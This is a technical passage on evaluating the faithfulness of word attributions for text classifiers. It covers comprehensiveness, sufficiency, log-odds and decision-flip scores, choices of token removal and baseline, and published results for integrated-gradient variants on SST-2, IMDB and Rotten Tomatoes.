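LIME did best on both scores. Gradients did slightly better than attention on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on sufficiency. Attention agreed best with the words people had marked, but that agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

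### Averaging over several lengths

Any single k is somewhat arbitrary. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, and also averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also call these averages AOPC, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that AOPC and comprehensiveness differ only in which removals they include.

On short texts, comprehensiveness depends on how these percentages are rounded to whole words. In the median SST-2 sentence, 1% and 5% are both less than one word. For the eight-word review, rounding up removes one, one, one, two and four words, and the average comprehensiveness is 0.21. Rounding down removes zero, zero, zero, one and four words, and the average drops to 0.11.

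The average also depends on the denominator. The printed formula for comprehensiveness includes a first step that removes no words, so it divides by six instead of five. This lowers every score by a sixth but cannot change a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues define the average for sufficiency "analogously". Read literally, that adds a step in which the classifier sees no words. With rounding up, the review's average sufficiency is 0.01 without that step and 0.11 with it. Comparing averages from two codebases therefore requires checking both the rounding and the denominator.

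Another limitation is that, at any fixed k, comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on which words are in the top group but not on how the attribution ranks or weights them within it. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, address this with "soft" versions of both metrics. For soft comprehensiveness, they set each number in a word's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, so an important word loses most of its embedding and a minor one loses little. For soft sufficiency, the attribution score is the probability of keeping each number. The soft versions use the whole attribution and need no k, but they work only with attribution scores between 0 and 1, so signed scores need rescaling first.

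### Dividing by the effect of an empty input

A classifier predicts some class even when it sees no words, and this can distort both comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a harmless Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one", which a classifier labelled as containing no personal attack. Human annotators had marked no words in the comment, but this empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient because the classifier predicts "no attack" by default.

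Their remedy is to measure how far the probability falls when every word goes, which they call the null difference:

$$N = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid \varnothing)\bigr)$$

They then divide the other falls by it. After some algebra, their normalised scores become

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\max(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x\setminus r_k))}{N}$$

$$\text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid r_k))}{N}$$

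with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. For normalised sufficiency, higher is better, the reverse of the ERASER convention. In the eight-word review, $N$ is 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57. Removing two words gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.79, so those words account for about four fifths of what the whole text contributes. Normalised sufficiency is 1. An empty rationale would score 0 on both.

When Carton and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, they found that the "no attack" rationales, which had appeared highly sufficient, were little more sufficient than an empty text.

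Normalising changes how much each text counts in the average. Dividing by $N$ cannot reverse the order of two attributions on a single text, because both have the same $N$, but it can reverse their order across a dataset, because texts with a small $N$ gain weight. If deleting all of a text's words lowers the classifier's confidence by only 0.05, a fall of 0.04 counts as 0.80, slightly more than the fall of 0.45 in the example. If the classifier is at least as confident with no words as with the full text, $N$ is zero and the scores are undefined. The simplest course is to leave such texts out and report how many there were.

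### Counting changed predictions

Two further measures record when the predicted class changes. They resemble the accuracy curves but need no labels.

One measure, often abbreviated DFFOT (decision flip, fraction of tokens), is the share of words that must be removed, in order of rank, to make the classifier prefer another class. A lower share is better. With two classes, the prediction changes when the probability drops below 0.5. In the example this happens at the third removal, so the share is 3/8, or 37.5%. The other measure, often abbreviated DFMIT (decision flip, most informative token), is how often removing only the top-ranked word changes the prediction. A higher rate is better. The example counts as a failure, since removing "superb" leaves the probability at 0.95.

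Both are easy to explain to someone who cares about the predicted label and not its probability. They also avoid the log-odds score's dependence on calibration. However, they only register a change that crosses the decision threshold. In the example, the fall from 0.95 to 0.52 does not count, but the much smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.46 does.

Finding the share of words removed before the prediction changes takes a lot of computation on long reviews, since it may require one run of the classifier per word. DeYoung and colleagues mention this as a reason for preferring their own scores. The measure also needs a rule for texts whose prediction never changes, which is likely when the classifier predicted its default class. Counting these texts as 100% is natural, but the average then partly reflects how many texts belong to the default class.

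The top-word measure removes a single word, so it favours leave-one-out, which picks its top word in the same way.

### Redundant words

"Superb" and "brilliant" are redundant in the same way as "dull" and "lifeless", because either word alone would be enough for the verdict. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether the test removes one word or both.

| | One word removed or kept | Two words removed or kept |
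|---|---|---|
| Log-odds score | −0.02 | −0.62 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Sufficiency | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.95 | 1 |

At one word, the removal scores make "superb" look almost irrelevant, but keeping only "superb" raises the classifier's output from 0.40 to 0.94, so sufficiency looks excellent. Both columns use the same attribution and classifier. Even a test of "the top 20%" could produce either column, because 1.6 words becomes two when code rounds to the nearest whole number and one when it rounds down.

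Sufficiency has the opposite fault, because it doesn't detect missing evidence. Suppose another attribution ranks "superb" first and "cast" second, and misses "brilliant". Keeping only its top two words gives a probability of, say, 0.95, for a sufficiency of 0.02, which is nearly as good as the −0.01 of the attribution that included both adjectives. Removing its top two words leaves 0.94, so its comprehensiveness is 0.03, compared with 0.45 for the other attribution. Of the two measures, only comprehensiveness detects the omission, provided the test removes at least two words.

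Carton and colleagues found an abusive Wikipedia comment in which annotators had marked one personal attack and missed another. The classifier was fully confident when given the marked words alone, but removing them lowered the probability by only 0.001, because the other attack was still there.

Good sufficiency with poor comprehensiveness can thus come from redundant evidence or from a classifier that predicts the same class by default. Running the classifier on an empty input helps to distinguish the two. In the example, the empty input gets 0.40, so something other than the default keeps the prediction positive after "superb" is deleted.

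Carton and colleagues tested how common redundancy is by dropping random words from each human rationale in six datasets, from none to all in steps of 5%. If the words are redundant, sufficiency should fall slowly, because the remaining words are enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness should fall fast, because any word returned to the rest of the text can restore the prediction. If the classifier needs several words together, the pattern should be reversed. With RoBERTa, the redundant pattern appeared in three datasets: SST, the Wikipedia comments, and a collection of long film reviews.

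People chose those rationales, so the result describes the texts and the classifier rather than any attribution method. But it suggests that redundancy is normal in film reviews, and that a low comprehensiveness score or a log-odds score near zero at a small k is weak evidence against an attribution. Plotting the probability after each removal, up to 50% of the words, will often show whether redundancy explains the score. If the probability stays high for several words and then drops sharply, as it does between the first and second removals in the example, the top-ranked words probably duplicated one another.

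## Choosing which words to remove and what to put in their place

All the scores above compare a text with an altered copy. To make the copy, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a word, how to rank the words, how many to remove and what to leave in each gap. The formulas don't specify most of these choices, so two people who run "the log-odds test" on the same classifier and attribution can get different numbers.

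### Merging subwords into words

Gradient and attention methods score tokens, and a tokenizer may split one word into several tokens. Some evaluators remove individual tokens, as in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022). But removing "scroll" from "scrolling" leaves "ing", which never stands alone in ordinary text. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that uses words as its default unit because subwords and special tokens can be hard to interpret.

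Perturbation methods avoid the problem if they remove all of a word's tokens together. For gradient methods, the library merges the token scores afterwards. Interpreto's *API* page lists five rules for merging them, including the mean, the maximum and the sum.

The rules for combining token scores into a word score can even give the same word opposite signs. In an example from the code of Inseq, another attribution library, three tokens score 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1. The sum is −0.3, the mean is −0.1 and the maximum is 0.3. Inseq's default takes the score furthest from zero and keeps its sign, which gives −0.7. The maximum would make the word evidence for the predicted class, while the other three rules would make it evidence against it. Interpreto's *integrated gradients* page lists the mean as the default, so the two libraries can rank the same words differently with their default settings.

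Summing a word's token scores suits a removal test best when the scores are contributions to the output, as with integrated gradients, because replacing a word replaces all its tokens and the sum preserves completeness. The mean undervalues words with several tokens. If three tokens contribute 0.2 each, the word scores 0.2, although the test removes all 0.6. When scores can't be negative, as with attention weights, the sum favors words with many tokens, so a rare name split into five can rank high by adding up small scores. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum token score so that the evaluation doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits words. Some dependence probably remains, since the largest of five noisy scores tends to exceed a single one.

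Gradient methods also need an earlier merge, which combines the hundreds of values in a token's embedding into one score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The mean keeps the sign and ranks tokens as the sum would, because every embedding has the same number of dimensions. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish evidence from counter-evidence.

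The classifier's special tokens should stay out of the ranking, even though many methods score them. BERT's prediction comes from the final vector of the classification token, so replacing that token disables the classifier instead of testing a word. A separator token marks the end of a text or the border between two texts. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) never masks it in question answering, because the model needs it to tell the question from the passage. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) goes further and leaves the whole question intact.

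### Ranking by signed or absolute score

A signed ranking orders words from the strongest evidence for the predicted class to the strongest evidence against it. An absolute ranking ignores the sign and starts with the words whose scores are furthest from zero. The two rankings are nearly the same on a one-sided review, but on a mixed review the same attribution can do very well in the test under one ranking and very poorly under the other.

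Suppose a classifier reads the invented review "gorgeous photography and a moving score but a lifeless script" and its "positive" logit is 2.0 above its "negative" logit, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. "Gorgeous" contributes +2.0 to this gap, "moving" +1.5, "lifeless" −1.9 and the rest of the text +0.4, and the attribution reports these contributions exactly. The review has ten words, so the top 20% is two words.

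| Ranking | Words removed | Logit gap afterwards | Probability of "positive" | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | gorgeous, moving | −1.5 | 0.18 | −1.57 |
| Absolute | gorgeous, lifeless | 1.9 | 0.87 | −0.01 |

With the absolute ranking, removing "gorgeous" lowers the gap by 2.0 and removing "lifeless" raises it by 1.9. The two effects nearly cancel, so the score is about the same as if "and" and "a" had been removed. SST-2 contains real reviews that mix positive and negative words, such as "first good, then bothersome", for which Sanyal and Ren show a prediction of "positive".

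Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, found the same effect in a model that predicts patient deaths from time series of hospital data. When they masked the top 10% of data points according to integrated gradients, 85.5% of the predictions stayed the same with a signed ranking and 97.4% with an absolute ranking.

They blame the measure, not the ranking, because the measure favors any method whose top-scored points all push the output in the same direction. They instead remove the points one at a time, in order of absolute score, and add up the size of every change in the output, so that a rise cannot cancel a fall. On this measure, where higher is better, the absolute ranking scored 0.342 and the signed one 0.248. The mixed review would give a similar reversal, with 1.50 for the absolute ranking and 1.40 for the signed one. But they acknowledge that a method can inflate the new measure by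 alternating positive and negative points.

Ranking words by absolute score, with a measure like theirs, can show which words had any influence. Finding the words that led to the verdict calls for signed scores, because the log-odds score and comprehensiveness improve only when the predicted class's probability falls. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which tests attributions for a dementia classifier, makes the same distinction. Masking a token should lower the probability of dementia only if its attribution is positive, while absolute scores describe the size of a token's contribution regardless of direction. Attention weights and gradient norms have no sign, so they are at a disadvantage in a log-odds test on mixed reviews even if they measure influence well.

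A signed ranking also has to use scores for the predicted class. In a two-class task, code that always computes scores for the positive class must reverse the ranking for every review classified as negative. When fewer than k% of the words have positive scores, Hase and colleagues allow the selection to stop short of k% rather than include words with negative scores. This keeps out words that count against the prediction, but the number of words removed may then differ between two attributions, which makes their test scores harder to compare.

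### One value of k or several

Testing several values of k takes more runs than testing one, but it shows whether a result depends on the cut-off. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, remove 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the tokens and calculate the area under the resulting curve. Hase and colleagues average over 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

Sanyal and Ren use k = 20% for their main results and vary k in an appendix. There they compare integrated gradients with two versions of their own discretized method, using DistilBERT on SST-2. At low k, there was no gap in log-odds between the methods. As k increased, the discretized versions did better, and the gap eventually levelled off. Sanyal and Ren conclude that integrated gradients may be equally good at finding the top 5% of words but represents the model's behaviour less well beyond that.

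Rounding could also explain the start of that curve. Since 5% of the median SST-2 sentence is less than one word, code that rounds down would remove nothing from it, and all methods would tie. Code that rounds up would remove one word, and the methods may agree on which word comes first. The far end of any such curve is not very informative either, because at 100% every attribution removes the same words and the gap between methods must close.

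Rounding matters more in short sentences. The table shows how many words a test would remove from the five-word sentence "a dull and lifeless film".

| k | Exact number | Rounded down | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

When rounding to the nearest whole number, Python's built-in function takes halves to the nearest even number, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 2.5 becomes 2. For comprehensiveness, Hase and colleagues round up the number of tokens they keep, so at the 5% and 10% removal levels they would remove nothing from a five-token text.

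Here, a k of 20% equals exactly one word only if the code counts five units. If it counts a final full stop as a word, 20% of six is 1.2, and rounding up removes two words. If it also counts the classification and separator tokens, 20% of eight is 1.6, and rounding to the nearest whole number removes two. Either way, the test removes 40% of the actual words, enough to delete both "dull" and "lifeless" instead of only one. Reporting the average number of words removed alongside k would reveal most of these differences.

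### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compare five methods of removal, which change the input to a transformer in different ways.

| Method | Length | Positions of the other words | What is left in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | shorter | later words move up | nothing |
| Zero or pad embedding | same | same | a position without a word |
| Mask token | same | same | a sign for a missing word |
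| Blocked attention | same | same | a word that no other token can use |
| Fluent substitute | usually the same | usually the same | another plausible word |

Deletion leaves only ordinary words, but it gives every later word a different position vector and makes neighbours of words that stood apart. The result may be ungrammatical, like "mostly effort", or grammatical but with a new meaning. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" leaves "a good film", so the classifier responds to a new claim as well as to a missing word. Lan and colleagues avoid deletion because it shifts positions and requires tokenizing the text again.

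Replacing a word with a zero embedding or a pad embedding keeps the sentence's length and the positions of the other words. The two replacements differ in BERT, whose pad token has its own nonzero embedding, though papers often treat them as equivalent. The model still adds a position vector to a zero embedding, and other tokens can still attend to the result, so the position isn't empty.

When a pad token replaces a word, what the test measures depends on the attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions the model should ignore. The mask normally hides all padding. If the code updates the mask after replacing a word, the model ignores the pad token, and the test measures the effect of blocking attention to that position. If the code leaves the mask unchanged, the classifier processes a pad token in the middle of a sentence, which it usually won't have seen in training.

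The mask token also preserves length and positions. BERT's pretraining teaches it to treat this token as a blank, but the model may also infer the missing word from its context, which can restore some of the removed evidence. In the running example, "an intermittently pleasing but mostly" suggests that something unflattering follows, even without "routine". Models such as GPT have no mask token.

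Blocking attention means setting every attention weight that points to the removed word to zero. Hase and colleagues then rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to one. The removed word can no longer affect other tokens, and nothing replaces it, but the other words keep their original positions, which leaves a gap in the position numbers. The method requires access to the model's attention mask, so it won't work with a classifier that accepts only text.

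A language model can fill the gap with a word that fits. Hase and colleagues sampled ten sets of replacements from a pretrained model and averaged the classifier's predictions over them, which took more than ten times as long as the other methods. The text usually stays grammatical, but the test now compares "routine" with the words a language model is likely to put in its place. If those are "dull" and "forgettable", the probability of "negative" will hardly fall, even if the classifier relied heavily on "routine".

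To find out which methods of removing words disturb a classifier least, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, with ten random seeds, on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, the same ones for every method, and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest with blocked attention and the mask token. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token did. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion gave accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than blocked attention did. Fluent substitutes regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method did.

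Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual an altered text is for the classifier. A method that makes the missing words easier to infer will also yield high accuracy, and a fluent substitute may lower accuracy by introducing the wrong sentiment. Still, the results support Hase and colleagues' recommendation to use blocked attention or the mask token with classifiers trained in the usual way. Training classifiers on texts with missing words eliminated most of the differences between methods.

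*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* averages its results over three ways of removing words, which are deleting them, blocking attention to them and replacing them with the mask token. Averaging makes the outcome less dependent on any one method, but separate results for each method would also show whether the attributions keep the same order across methods.

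### Inputs made only of mask or pad tokens

An ideal replacement token would not favour either class. Sinha Roy and Kundu checked this by giving a model inputs made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of pad tokens.

| Number of tokens in the input | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output when all are mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output when all are pad tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

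The figures are labelled only as "model output". Some exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities and are probably logits. If they are differences between two logits, the values at length 25 correspond to probabilities of 0.51 for mask tokens and 0.69 for pad tokens. Mask tokens would then make the two classes almost equally likely, while pad tokens would favour one class. This advantage of mask tokens depends on length, since a single mask token gives nearly the same output as a single pad token.

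Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed the pad token's embedding, while the mask token came to stand for any word. The classifier may also never have learned to treat pad tokens as neutral, because training normally hides them.

They ran this check to choose an attribution baseline, and they report better scores with the mask token as the baseline. The check is also useful for choosing the replacement token. If pad tokens push a classifier towards "positive", replacing any words in a negative review will tend to lower the probability of "negative", even if the words were unimportant. In a positive review, the same push will partly hide the drop in the probability of "positive" from losing important words. The effect might be weaker in a test that replaces a fifth of the words than in an input with no words at all, but the check takes only a few runs on one's own classifier.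 Calculating the log-odds score separately for reviews predicted positive and negative can also help reveal such a push.

### Defaults in evaluation code

Evaluation libraries set defaults for many of these choices. In time_interpret, the log_odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency functions all default to 20% and zero replacement. Sanyal and Ren replace words for the log-odds score but delete them for comprehensiveness. Two papers can therefore both report "comprehensiveness at 20%" when one replaced words and the other deleted them.

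The meaning of zero depends on what the user passes to the function. For embeddings, it is a vector of zeros. For token IDs, 0 is the pad token in BERT but the token that opens every text in RoBERTa. The 20% is ambiguous too. The library was written for time series and expects one attribution for every input value, so someone who passes embeddings may drop a fifth of the numbers in the embeddings instead of a fifth of the words.

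A paper that says only that it used the library's log-odds metric omits all of this. To find out what the score measured, a reader has to look in the code for the call's arguments, the form of the input and the library version, since defaults can change between releases.

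## Published scores on SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes

Three papers on variants of integrated gradients report log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores from nearly the same setup. Sanyal and Ren designed it in 2021 to test discretized integrated gradients (DIG). *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) followed it closely to test the method of that name (SIG), and Sinha Roy and Kundu used it in 2024 for uniform discretized integrated gradients (UDIG). All three papers test attributions for fine-tuned DistilBERT and BERT classifiers on the three review datasets, with k set to 20%. The DIG and SIG papers also include RoBERTa, so each covers nine combinations of classifier and dataset.

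With few exceptions, each paper's own method gets the best scores in its tables. Together, though, the tables suggest that the attribution baseline often affects the scores more than the choice of method does.

### How DIG, UDIG and SIG work

Ordinary integrated gradients moves every word of a text at once along a straight line from the baseline embedding to its own embedding. DIG bends that line towards real words, working backwards from the actual word. At each step it picks an anchor from the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, then adjusts the anchor so that every dimension of its embedding lies between the word's value and the baseline's.

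Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with the word at (4, 2), the baseline at (0, 0) and four steps between them. For an anchor at (3, 5), DIG keeps the 3 because it lies between 0 and 4, but the 5 is outside the range from 0 to 2. DIG replaces the 5 with 1.5, the value a quarter of the way from the word to the baseline, so the path passes through (3, 1.5). The greedy version of DIG picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, while the MaxCount version picks the one with the most dimensions already in range.

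Since each anchor depends on the one before it, the path can stray from the straight line. In UDIG, Sinha Roy and Kundu therefore first mark equally spaced points on that line, then look for a real word near each point using the same two rules. UDIG also starts from the mask token instead of DIG's pad token.

Enguehard raises a different objection to the straight line. Halfway along it, every word is a blend of itself and the baseline, and the blended sentence may mean something else or nothing at all. SIG handles one word at a time and leaves the others intact. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^{i}$ is the full text with the mask token in place of that word only, and the score for dimension $j$ of its embedding is

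$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x}^{i} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{i}))}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

Adding up the dimensions gives the score of the word:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{i})$$

SIG then divides all the scores in a text by their norm, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The right-hand side of the last equation is the leave-one-out score of word $i$, the fall in the output when the mask token replaces it. With an exact integral, SIG therefore ranks words exactly as this score does, and a word's total depends only on the two ends of the path. For a 25-word sentence, SIG with 50 steps computes 1,250 gradients to approximate numbers that 26 ordinary runs of the classifier would give exactly. On 2,000 IMDB reviews, SIG took about five days for BERT on one GPU.

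Enguehard states the equation as a completeness property but does not include leave-one-out in the comparison. The equivalence makes it hard to accept the paper's explanation that SIG scores well because the interpolated sentences keep their meaning. A simpler explanation is that SIG shares leave-one-out's built-in advantage in removal tests.

### Scores for DistilBERT on SST-2

The table collects scores for one classifier and dataset from all three papers. The second column gives the attribution baseline, not the replacement token.

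| Method | Baseline | Source | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | none | Sanyal and Ren | −0.402 | 0.112 | 0.375 |
| Integrated gradients | pad | Sanyal and Ren | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 |
| DIG, greedy | pad | Sanyal and Ren | −1.222 | 0.310 | 0.237 |
| DIG, MaxCount | pad | Sanyal and Ren | −1.259 | 0.307 | 0.241 |
| UDIG | mask | Sinha Roy and Kundu | −1.653 | 0.389 | 0.165 |
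| DIG, greedy | mask | Enguehard | −1.69 | 0.384 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | mask | Enguehard | −1.96 | 0.445 | 0.151 |
| SIG | pad | Enguehard | −1.993 | 0.466 | 0.108 |
| SIG | mask | Enguehard | −2.02 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

DIG does clearly better than integrated gradients on every score with a pad baseline, but worse on every score with a mask baseline. Integrated gradients with a mask baseline also beats UDIG, a more complicated method that uses the same baseline.

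### The reversal between pad and mask baselines

The reversal also occurs in settings other than DistilBERT on SST-2. Enguehard ran integrated gradients and greedy DIG with both baselines in all nine settings, and in almost all of them, the method that scored better changed with the baseline.

| Settings (out of nine) in which DIG beat integrated gradients | Pad baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
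| Log-odds score | 8 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 9 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 8 | 1 |

When the mask token replaced the pad token as the baseline, comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.19 for integrated gradients and 0.02 for DIG over the nine settings. The largest change was for DistilBERT on IMDB, where the score rose from 0.186 to 0.534 for integrated gradients and from 0.297 to 0.304 for DIG.

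This weakens the case for DIG considerably. Sanyal and Ren compared bent and straight paths that both started from the pad token, and concluded that straight paths work poorly for text. Enguehard's results suggest that the pad token was the larger problem. Enguehard argues that training never gives the pad token's embedding a meaning, so it could lie close to some words and far from others by chance, while the mask token should be roughly neutral between them.

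Switching from a pad to a mask baseline also reduced SIG's lead over integrated gradients. Its average lead in comprehensiveness fell from 0.20 to 0.03, and integrated gradients scored higher in two settings, RoBERTa on IMDB and DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes. SIG's own scores hardly changed. This makes sense because SIG's baseline changes one word and keeps the rest of the sentence intact, whereas the baseline of integrated gradients consists entirely of pad or mask tokens.

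A later test on a different kind of model reproduced neither finding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) examines explanations of a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, an orientation towards goals and achieving them. The tests used four collections of text, including one of sentences from IMDB reviews, and four baselines for integrated gradients. The mask baseline did worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, by a small but statistically significant margin, and the zero, pad and average-embedding baselines did about equally well. With a zero baseline, SIG was no better than integrated gradients overall and took ten times as long. It improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens.

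Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by absolute score and measured the absolute change in the rating, so the effects of removing words that push the rating in opposite directions could partly cancel out. Their model also output a rating rather than a class probability. Any of these differences might explain why the mask token lost its advantage. Their results are at least a reason to try several baselines on one's own classifier before adopting the mask token.

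*Noiser* (2025) also uses SIG as a comparison method, but for attributing the output of large language models rather than explaining a sentiment classifier.

### Did the replacement token change too?

Enguehard presents the change from pad to mask as a change of attribution baseline. Gradient times input can be used to check this because it has no baseline. Its attributions should be the same in the pad and mask tables, and so should its scores if the tests were the same. In five of the nine settings, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency matched to three decimals, but its log-odds score differed.

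| Gradient times input | Log-odds in pad table | Log-odds in mask table | Comprehensiveness in both | Sufficiency in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.806 | −0.438 | 0.143 | 0.438 |
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.454 | −0.263 | 0.092 | 0.439 |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.211 | −0.121 | 0.062 | 0.363 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.152 | −0.257 | 0.068 | 0.315 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | −0.402 | −0.412 | 0.112 | 0.375 |

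If the ranking of the words had changed, all three scores should have moved. The most likely explanation is that the log-odds test replaced words with pad tokens in one set of runs and mask tokens in the other. In Sanyal and Ren's setup, only the log-odds test uses a replacement token. If Enguehard's scoring code worked the same way, changing that token would affect only the log-odds score.

This is an inference from the numbers. time_interpret, the library Enguehard released with the paper, lets the user choose the replacement token for all three scores, and its documentation doesn't record which token the experiments used. Passing the mask token to all three functions should have changed all three scores, so the pattern fits code in which comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not depend on a replacement token.

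The remaining four settings are less clear-cut. On IMDB, comprehensiveness changed slightly for all three classifiers, and sufficiency changed slightly for RoBERTa and BERT. Different random samples of reviews could explain these changes. For RoBERTa on SST-2, comprehensiveness fell from 0.085 to 0.076 and sufficiency rose from 0.398 to 0.426, so something else must have changed there as well.

A log-odds score from the pad tables therefore can't be compared with one from the mask tables, even for the same method, classifier and dataset. Comparisons between methods within one table are still fair in that the same test was used for every method.

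Comprehensiveness is the clearest measure of how much of the reversal survives. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose from 0.251 (Enguehard's rerun of Sanyal and Ren's 0.248) to 0.445 with the switch to the mask baseline. The comprehensiveness of gradient times input stayed at 0.112, which suggests that the test itself had not changed. So the mask baseline gave integrated gradients a better ranking, at least by this measure.

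In this setting, the replacement token seems to have had little effect on the log-odds score either. The score changed by 0.01 for gradient times input and by 0.03 for SIG, whose comprehensiveness also barely changed. For integrated gradients, it fell from −0.954 to −1.96, probably mostly because of a better ranking.

For BERT on SST-2, the same reasoning instead suggests that replacing words with mask tokens disturbed the classifier less than replacing them with pad tokens did. The comprehensiveness of gradient times input, DIG and SIG changed by 0.005 or less, but their log-odds scores all got worse, with DIG going from −0.879 to −0.777 and SIG from −1.30 to −1.19. The log-odds score of integrated gradients still improved, from −0.658 to −0.981, so its gain from a better ranking was probably larger than that change.

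On Rotten Tomatoes, switching from pad to mask tokens nearly halved the score of gradient times input for BERT but made it more negative for DistilBERT. So no single correction would put the pad and mask tables on the same scale.

### UDIG and its pad-baseline rivals

Sinha Roy and Kundu compared UDIG with integrated gradients and DIG, and UDIG had the best log-odds score in all six of their settings. But UDIG differs from the other two methods in both its path and its baseline, since it uses a mask baseline and they appear to have kept the pad baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu's SST-2 scores for integrated gradients match those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a pad baseline, on all three measures and for both DistilBERT and BERT. Sinha Roy and Kundu's log-odds score of −1.229 for DIG with DistilBERT also matches a result that Sanyal and Ren report for a pad-baseline path with extra points added.

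The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the new path from that of the mask token. It omits integrated gradients with a mask baseline, which Enguehard had published the year before.

| | Log-odds, UDIG | Log-odds, integrated gradients with mask | Comprehensiveness, UDIG | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | −1.653 | −1.96 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
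| BERT, SST-2 | −1.024 | −0.981 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | −0.966 | −1.50 | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| BERT, IMDB | −1.082 | −1.58 | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.531 | −0.540 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −1.073 | −1.19 | 0.280 | 0.307 |

Integrated gradients has the higher comprehensiveness in all six settings and the better log-odds score in five. The scores come from separate experiments, so they should be compared with caution. Sinha Roy and Kundu used about 650 IMDB reviews, while Enguehard used 2,000. Sinha Roy and Kundu also write that they masked the top words for both measures but don't specify the token, so the log-odds columns may come from different tests. Still, the gap in comprehensiveness is consistent enough that the published evidence gives no reason to prefer UDIG's path to a straight line from the mask token.

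UDIG also takes six times as long as integrated gradients when both use 30 steps. Sinha Roy and Kundu therefore ran UDIG with 10 steps and integrated gradients with 60, so that both took equally long. UDIG still scored better on Rotten Tomatoes, with −1.128 against −0.936. Its score with 10 steps was also better than its score with 30, which was −1.073. However, the two methods still used different baselines in this test.

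### Where log-odds and comprehensiveness disagree

The measures usually agree on which method is best in a setting, but they can rank the others quite differently. For BERT on IMDB with pad baselines, Enguehard's log-odds and comprehensiveness scores rank three methods in opposite orders. One of the three is GradientShap, which averages gradients at random points between the text and a baseline.

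| BERT on IMDB, pad table | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.654 | 0.087 | 0.299 |
| GradientShap | −0.622 | 0.088 | 0.358 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.577 | 0.117 | 0.288 |

The same thing happened for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes. Gradient times input had a slightly better log-odds score than integrated gradients (−0.806 against −0.795) but much lower comprehensiveness (0.143 against 0.201).

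Such a pattern could come from a few collapsed probabilities or from the different ways of removing words, and some evidence here supports the second explanation. In the mask table for BERT on IMDB, the log-odds score of gradient times input shrinks to −0.291 while its comprehensiveness stays at 0.089. The two measures also no longer disagree, as both rank integrated gradients first, GradientShap second and gradient times input last. Part of the score for gradient times input in the pad table may therefore have come from the pad tokens rather than the words they replaced.

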